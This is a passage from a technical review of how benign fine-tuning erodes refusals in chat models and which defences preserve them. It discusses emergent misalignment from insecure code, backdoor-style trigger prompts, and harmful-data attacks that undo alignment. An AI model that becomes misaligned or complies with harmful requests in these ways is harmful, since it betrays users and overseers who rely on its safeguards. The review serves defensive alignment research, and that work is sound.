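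Harmless data probably don't erase information that harmful data leave intact, but refitting a probe after harmless fine-tuning would provide better evidence. A successful probe would show only that a classifier can find the information, not that the model uses it. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), researchers removed the refusal direction from Qwen2.5's activations and fitted a new probe to what remained. The probe still detected harmful intent with an AUC of 0.949. A model can therefore contain the information needed to recognize harm outside the direction associated with refusing.

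Much of that information probably comes from pretraining. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that some probes trained on base models, which have had no alignment, also work on their instruction-tuned versions. Alignment may therefore change what a model does with its features more than the features themselves.

### How curvature can move safety-sensitive weights

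Springer and colleagues ask how training on one task can move weights that matter for another when the two seem unrelated. Let θ⋆ be the aligned weights and Δθ the change during fine-tuning. They measure the loss of safety by how much less probability the model gives to the ideal responses. For small changes, this is approximately

½ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information for the safety behaviour. Most changes are harmless if only a few directions in F have large values. An update of length η in a random direction among n weights would cost η²tr(F)/(2n) on average, which should be tiny in a model with billions of weights.

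Training updates are not random, however. Springer and colleagues state three conditions under which damage follows:

1. Safety depends strongly on a small set of weight directions, M, and hardly at all on the others.
2. The fine-tuning gradient g is at first almost orthogonal to M.
3. The gradient turns towards M as the weights change.

Under gradient flow, the weights after a short time t are

θ(t) − θ⋆ = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + O(t³).

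The first term hardly enters M because of the second condition. The next term can enter M because ∇g describes how the gradient changes from place to place.

Fine-tuning can damage safety even when its initial gradient does not change the safety-sensitive weights. Let a task weight a and a safety-sensitive weight s both start at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss near the start be ½(1 − a)² + c·a·s. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only a. After a short training time t, a is about t and the gradient for s is about ct, so s has moved to about −ct²/2. If the safety loss is ½λs², it grows as λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16.

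The general theorem gives a lower bound on movement into M, weighted by its effect on safety:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ⋆)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³).

P is the projection onto M, ε limits the initial overlap and γ measures how strongly the gradient turns towards M. Squaring this movement gives the fourth power. Springer and colleagues' claim that the damage is inevitable holds only under the third condition, which they assume. The bound is also uninformative until t exceeds roughly 2ε/γ. Their formula for the safety loss leaves out terms of order t³, which are larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the two stated bounds alone don't establish the fourth-power law.

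The experiments test only part of the theory, since Springer and colleagues did not measure γ or test the growth rate. They confirm that a few directions dominate the Fisher information in the models studied. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from a compressed version of the weights. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for bad medical advice and risky financial advice than for ordinary harmless data. It did not clearly identify one damaging subset of Alpaca, and for LoRA it did not track harmfulness well. Calculating the score requires the fine-tuned weights, so developers can use it as a warning before a safety evaluation but not before training.

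This theory explains how harmless training can change safety-sensitive weights. It does not cover whether harm features disappear, move or stay, so it is compatible with most accounts of what then goes wrong inside the model.

### Alignment in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that alignment is fragile because it mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of aligned models differed most from those of their base versions at the first few tokens. The base version of Llama-2 answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

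The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. If these are 0.5 and 0.8 in the base model, the product is 0.4. If alignment lowers only the first, to 0.01, the product falls to 0.008. Training on helpful answers to harmless instructions can then raise the probability of a compliant opening again, and alignment has not made the rest of the harmful answer less likely to follow.

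To test this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned with a loss that protects the opening. It multiplies the gradient for token t by

2/(1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ),

where p is the current probability of the training token and p₀ its probability under the aligned model. Once p has doubled, the multiplier is 0.4 with β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.97 with β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth. (For the first token, β was 0.5.) On dialogue summaries, this reduced Llama-2's compliance with harmful requests from 23.4% to 3.2%, while the summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1.

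That is good evidence that the opening matters in harmless fine-tuning. But the method may also help by making the model learn less, since accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. Shallow alignment also doesn't explain why Gemma kept its refusals after training on the same dialogues, even though it begins 96.7% of them with "I am unable" and its difference from its base version is also concentrated in the first tokens. The explanation doesn't identify which internal features or layers change either, so feature distortion could still be the cause of a different opening.

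### A broken link between recognition and refusal

According to Guo and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm largely intact but breaks the link, or routing, from that representation to a refusal. They use the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activity after each earlier layer, to see which answer scores higher at that point. In the aligned Llama-3.1, the refusal signal overtakes the compliance signal in the late layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal signal still rises, but the compliance signal rises earlier and further. The invented refusal scores follow the same pattern.

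Guo and colleagues also copied the activity at the first answer position from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance signals, and patching earlier layers restored less. This shows that the output layer hardly changed. Guo and colleagues take it as evidence that the final layer is the main cause, but a patch there nearly determines the answer by construction, because only the output layer comes after it. Patches in earlier layers are also at a disadvantage, because later layers still receive unpatched activity from the other positions.

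Another argument is based on sharpness, which Guo and colleagues measured as the largest value of the Fisher information in each layer, using refusals as the target answers. After fine-tuning, this value rose 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The rise could be an effect of losing refusals rather than the cause. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the squared gradient for a refusal is proportional to (1 − p)². A fall in p from 0.95 to 0.5 therefore raises the squared gradient a hundredfold, wherever in the network the damage began.

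The ease of recovery is more persuasive. Training on ten safety examples reduced compliance to zero in models that had been trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough for models trained on 5,000. So few examples seem unlikely to rebuild a general ability to recognize harm. Guo and colleagues also found that starting the answer with a refusal phrase reduced compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one aligned version of Llama-3.1 and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This is weaker support for their account, because Qi and colleagues saw a similar improvement in a base model that had never learned to refuse.

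A competing explanation to routing is that a few harmless examples weaken safety because their gradients conflict with it. Such conflict makes the loss of safety worse but isn't necessary for it. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, compliance still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson studied a simpler case of knowledge that survives but no longer determines the answer. In Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, small language models learned to classify the sentiment of a text and then its topic. For an old task with a set S of possible answers, the probability of the correct answer y is

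p(y) = p(y | S) · p(S).

The first factor measures how well the model distinguishes the old answers, and the second, p(S), is the probability that it gives any of them. During training on the new task, p(S) fell in all 18 runs, while the model's ability to distinguish the old answers improved in 16. In one set of runs, ordinary accuracy on the old task fell to zero, but the models still picked the right answer 63% to 81% of the time when they had to choose from S. These runs show that a model can fail completely at a task without having lost the features for it, though they didn't test safety behaviour.

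### Whether safety has directions of its own

Several of these accounts suppose that safety depends on a small part of the model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested in five Llama and Qwen models whether that part is specific to safety. They took the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights and kept only the part of later fine-tuning updates that lay in those directions. Compared with keeping an equal number of random directions, this preserved more of the accuracy gain from mathematics training and more of the harm from harmful training. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

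The overlap between updates was no more specific to safety. Updates from useful and harmful training shared more of their main directions with each other than either shared with the alignment update. This helps explain why harmless training affects safety, since it changes some of the same directions as harmful training. It doesn't explain why refusals can disappear while knowledge mostly survives, as happened after LoRA training on 5,000 examples.

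A Fisher matrix dominated by a few directions is compatible with this finding, because those directions can be sensitive for other abilities too. The finding also conflicts less with the probe results than it seems to, because it counts against an isolated safety subspace but not against a linear harm feature. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable because harmful and harmless prompts produce activity in overlapping main directions. But the main directions are only those with the most variation. The prompts could differ along a direction with only 1% of the variation, and a probe could still separate them perfectly.

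### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Narrow training can also change behaviour far beyond refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and found that it became misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the data presented it as being for educational purposes. The effect can be small. In nine open models, insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. It also depends on the topic of the training data. Qwen2.5 models resisted insecure code, but bad medical advice made the 7-billion-parameter version misaligned.

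In 2025, Wang and colleagues attributed emergent misalignment to a shift in persona features, which they found with sparse autoencoders. On this account, the model learns features for different kinds of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning on the narrow data strengthens an undesirable one. This fits the result of the educational control well, because the code is the same but implies a different intention. That result would be hard to explain by the amount of weight change alone.

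Persona features are a weaker explanation when the fine-tuning data are dialogue summaries or school mathematics, which don't suggest a harmful character. Such data might strengthen a persona that always complies, but that would have to be measured separately. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for an explanation closer to forgetting, in which narrow training erodes the earlier alignment. The two explanations could be tested by fine-tuning a base model, which has no alignment to erode, on insecure code. If its character changed in the same way, erosion could not be the whole cause.

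### An experiment to tell the accounts apart

The random-head mechanism can't explain the loss of refusals, but uneven change might. Studies so far haven't established where in the network it happens. Researchers could fine-tune a chat model on harmless data until it stops refusing harmful requests, refit a probe at a middle layer, and then swap the layers above that point between the original and fine-tuned models. The results would differ depending on which of the possible causes is responsible.

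| Main effect of fine-tuning | Refitted probe at the middle layer | Fine-tuned lower layers, original upper layers | Original lower layers, fine-tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the harm features | Fails | Complies | Refuses |
| Moves the harm features | Succeeds | Complies | Refuses |
| Changes the layers that use them | Succeeds | Refuses | Complies |

The logit-lens results and the quick recovery make the last row most likely for Llama-3.1, while Li and colleagues' probes suggest that at least some features also move in Llama-2. The layer exchange needs harmless prompts as a control, because layers from different models may not work together. The experiment should also record how far the features of harmful and harmless prompts move, since feature distortion predicts uneven change.

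## Weight averaging and penalties as ways to keep safety behaviour

If fine-tuning removes refusals in much the same way that it reduces CLIP's accuracy on sketches, methods that preserve that accuracy should also help preserve refusals. Researchers have adapted several of these methods to chat models. The methods are worth using only if they work better than the simpler approach of mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

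### Averaging with the aligned model

WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) does the same for chat models, but uses the aligned model's weights instead of the pretrained ones. The fine-tuned weights make up a share λ of the average.

The choice of anchor matters because a language model doesn't learn to refuse until after pretraining. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged each of two instruction-tuned models with its pretrained base version. The averaged models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell to about the level of the base models.

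In the invented refusal example of the previous section, fine-tuning lowered the refusal score of a harmful request from −1 + 2 = +1 to −3 + 2 = −1. If the score is linear in the weights, the averaged model gives harmful requests a score of 1 − 2λ, so it refuses them when λ is below 0.5. But it then also loses more than half of everything else it learned in fine-tuning.

RESTA keeps the whole fine-tuning update and adds a safety vector to it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, compute the vector in three steps:

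1. Fine-tune the aligned model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which gives θ_unsafe.
2. Take the difference δ = θ_aligned − θ_unsafe.
3. Add γδ to the weights of any model fine-tuned from θ_aligned. They use γ = 0.5.

RESTA, which adds a safety vector to a fine-tuned model's weights, was tested on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers to 550 harmful questions from 2.2% to 33.6%, and RESTA reduced it to 13.2%. With full fine-tuning, RESTA reduced the share from 22.2% to 4.7%. It lowered accuracy on the new tasks by an average of only 0.8 points with LoRA and 0.1 with full fine-tuning. The safety vector came from some of the same 550 questions, but on three other sets of questions RESTA still removed about two-thirds of the harmful answers from the LoRA models.

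RESTA can restore refusals without reversing the change that removed them. Suppose a model refuses when a request's score is positive, and training on harmful answers lowers the general contribution to that score to −3 but leaves the contribution of harmful content at 2. A harmful request then scores −1, and the model answers it. Adding the safety vector with γ = 1 raises the contribution of harmful content to 4, so the request scores +1 and the model refuses, even though the general contribution is still −3. RESTA's success therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning moved the model along the safety vector.

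Adding random noise to a model's weights can make it less harmful. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on data that included 10% harmful examples, then added noise of this kind. More noise led to fewer harmful answers, but it also reduced accuracy on the task, almost to zero at the highest noise level. We can therefore infer little about why a method lowers the harmful rate unless the model remains useful and an untargeted change of similar size doesn't have the same effect.

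### Changing only the layers that fail a test

Averaging changes every layer. Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced, changes only those whose updates seem to depart from alignment. For each layer, it takes the difference between the aligned and base weights, V = W_aligned − W_base, and computes

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It then compares the LoRA update ΔW with CΔW. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with CΔW.

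Hsu and colleagues describe this as a projection onto the directions of alignment, with C as a faster approximation of the exact formula. But C also changes the size of the update, multiplying the part along each main direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the strength of that direction. These factors add up to ‖V‖. In a layer with 4,096 outputs and ‖V‖ = 10, they would average 0.002, so unless the update lies mostly in the few strongest directions, the step removes nearly all of it. Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by returning the selected layers to their aligned weights.

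One result fits this reading closely. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, C was applied to every layer. The model then scored 1.055 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.058 for the original model. On a test of general conversation, it scored 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the original.

When the training data is harmless, changing a few layers is enough. After training on dialogue summaries, changing seven layers reduced Llama-2's harmfulness from 1.27 to 1.06 without making its summaries worse. For Llama-3-8B, harmfulness hardly changed (1.16 to 1.15) and the summary score fell by 1.4 points. After training on Alpaca, Safe LoRA reduced Llama-2's harmfulness from 2.25 to 1.09, while mixing in safety examples reduced it only to 2.04. That comparison is unfair to mixing, because the training set apparently contained about ten safety examples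 among 50,000 others.

SafeMERGE uses the same similarity test but a different repair. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, train a second LoRA update, ΔW_s, on up to 2,500 safety examples. In each layer that fails the test, they replace the task update ΔW_f with

αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s.

They also tried selecting layers by how far the weights had moved instead of by direction. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics, selection by distance lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 42.1% and the harmful rate from 28.3% to 17.4%. Selection by direction gave an accuracy of 78.5% and a harmful rate of 8.8%. Distance was a poor guide to which layers to repair, much as total distance from the pretrained weights was a poor guide to the robustness of image classifiers. The 42.1% accuracy is also far below the model's 73.8% before fine-tuning, so the merged layers must have worked badly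 with the others, beyond any loss of the mathematics learned in fine-tuning.

### Constraining the update during training

SaLoRA builds the constraint into training. Li and colleagues pass about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the aligned model and find the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. With these directions as the columns of U, the layer's weights become

W = W₀ + (I − UUᵀ)(BA − B₀A₀),

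where B₀A₀ is the starting value of the LoRA update BA. The factor I − UUᵀ removes any part of the update that would change the layer's output along the 32 directions. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, that blocks less than 1% of the directions.

After training on Alpaca with rank-16 LoRA, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 15.7% for Safe LoRA and 3.5% for SaLoRA. A probe trained on the original model also stayed about as accurate after SaLoRA, but not after ordinary LoRA. This supports the feature account better than a low harmful rate alone, because SaLoRA preserved the features it was meant to preserve. A stronger test would block 32 random directions for comparison.

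SaLoRA also did better than LoRA on a set of commonsense tasks, with 62.9% accuracy compared with 59.2%. But SaLoRA starts its update from directions that matter for the new task, and without this start it did worse than LoRA. The constraint evidently lowers accuracy, and the better starting point more than makes up for the loss.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) retested SaLoRA on a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data. The refusal rate was 82% before fine-tuning, 95% after LoRA and 99% after SaLoRA. Ordinary LoRA had already raised the refusal rate, so SaLoRA had no loss to prevent. When 5% of the training data was harmful, attacks still succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen.

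Other methods constrain the model's outputs. Qi and colleagues also tested their method, which protects an answer's first tokens, on database queries. It lowered Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 15.4% to 3.2% and its task score only from 99.1 to 98.5. In mathematics, Gemma lost no accuracy, although Llama-2 had lost some. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 4.6% of harmful requests with the method, compared with 88.9% without it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens to protect by comparing the aligned and base models' probabilities, rather than by position alone.

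### Comparisons with mixing in safety examples

Djuhera and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on school mathematics and on medical questions, and the table averages the eight results. The harmful rate is the share of unsafe responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

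| Method | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 70.3 | 23.2 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 70.3 | 12.0 |
| RESTA | 62.4 | 13.4 |
| Merging with the aligned model | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0 | 8.9 |

Merging with the aligned model kept about two-thirds of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning and removed about four-fifths of the added harm. Picking one of the two models at random for each request would remove only a third of the added harm for the same accuracy. So averaging works for refusals too, but less well than for CLIP, where the averaged model beat both originals on both measures.

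RESTA removed most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, although it had barely lowered scores in Bhardwaj and colleagues' own tests. On Qwen-2.5, mathematics accuracy fell from 77.0% to 56.3%, close to the 54.6% before fine-tuning. In the earlier tests, fine-tuning had raised most scores by only a few points, so there was less improvement to lose.

Mixing in safety examples restored the original harmful rate without reducing average task accuracy. Only SafeMERGE did better, and it also trains on safety examples from the same public collection. Its harmful rate is lower than that of the original models, so some of the improvement must come from new safety training, not just preservation. Merging the same layers with the unchanged aligned model would show how much the new training contributes.

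Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared two penalties, the KL penalty on outputs and LDIFS, which acts on features, with mixing harmless examples into the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For mixing, they added 5% harmless examples, either picked at random or selected because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. They left refusals out of the selected examples because refusals made the model's answers less coherent.

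| Defence | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Arithmetic with swapped symbols (%) | Questions in Faroese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

The last two columns give accuracy after training on harmless tasks. The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also stopped the model from learning, for example, that a plus sign now meant something else. It did no harm on the Faroese task, so the harm seems to depend on how strongly the new task contradicts what the model already does.

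LDIFS had reduced forgetting in CLIP, but it had no effect here. The penalty may have been too weak at the chosen strength, since the model also learned its harmful specialty as well as it did without a penalty. It is also possible, but less likely, that feature change isn't what makes the model misaligned. Most of these scores come from single runs, and they measure emergent misalignment rather than refusals.

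Mixing safety data into the fine-tuning data is a strong but unreliable baseline. *DataRx* (2026) reports that randomly chosen safety data gave highly inconsistent results, and argues that the examples should supply whatever safety signals the model lacks. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that models learn stock refusals easily but lose them easily in later fine-tuning. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models trained on acceptable research tasks later behaved badly where privacy mattered. Adding four times as much general safety data as task data did not reliably prevent this.

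Prompts can also help preserve safety behaviour. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data, each beginning with a secret prompt that the developer adds to every request after training. Hsu and colleagues tested it on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. It reduced Llama-2's harmfulness score from 2.63 to 1.48, while ordinary safety examples reduced it to 1.32 and Safe LoRA to 1.30. A reminder to behave responsibly, added only when the model is in use, reduced the harmful rate of Li and colleagues' LoRA model from 23.7% to 11.7%.

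### Whether protecting safety must cost capability

Ponkshe and colleagues found no weight directions that serve safety alone. They conclude that projection can't remove harm without a comparable loss of useful learning. In one test, they fine-tuned models on mathematics with 20% harmful data, and removing the part of the update that lay in the main directions of alignment reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. They also repeated their weight tests on individual layers and found none that separated harmful from useful learning, so choosing layers carefully, as Safe LoRA does, doesn't fully solve the problem.

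A task may use a direction without needing it. Suppose a task is solved whenever two weights satisfy a + b = 1, and safety requires b to stay at 0. Gradient descent from zero moves both weights to 0.5. Resetting b to 0 after training leaves a + b = 0.5, so the model loses half of what it learned. Freezing b at 0 during training instead lets a grow to 1, which solves the task completely. A loss in task performance is unavoidable only if the task needs b itself.

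This favours constraints during training over projection afterwards. SaLoRA's results fit the argument, as do Gemma's with protected opening tokens, though Llama-2's loss in mathematics shows that such constraints can reduce task performance. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which protects the features involved in refusal during training, reports far better preservation than its baselines and competitive task performance. Such constraints can work even if safety has no directions of its own, as long as the model can learn the new task in another way. That condition is most likely to fail for tasks that contradict the model's existing behaviour, like the arithmetic with swapped symbols.
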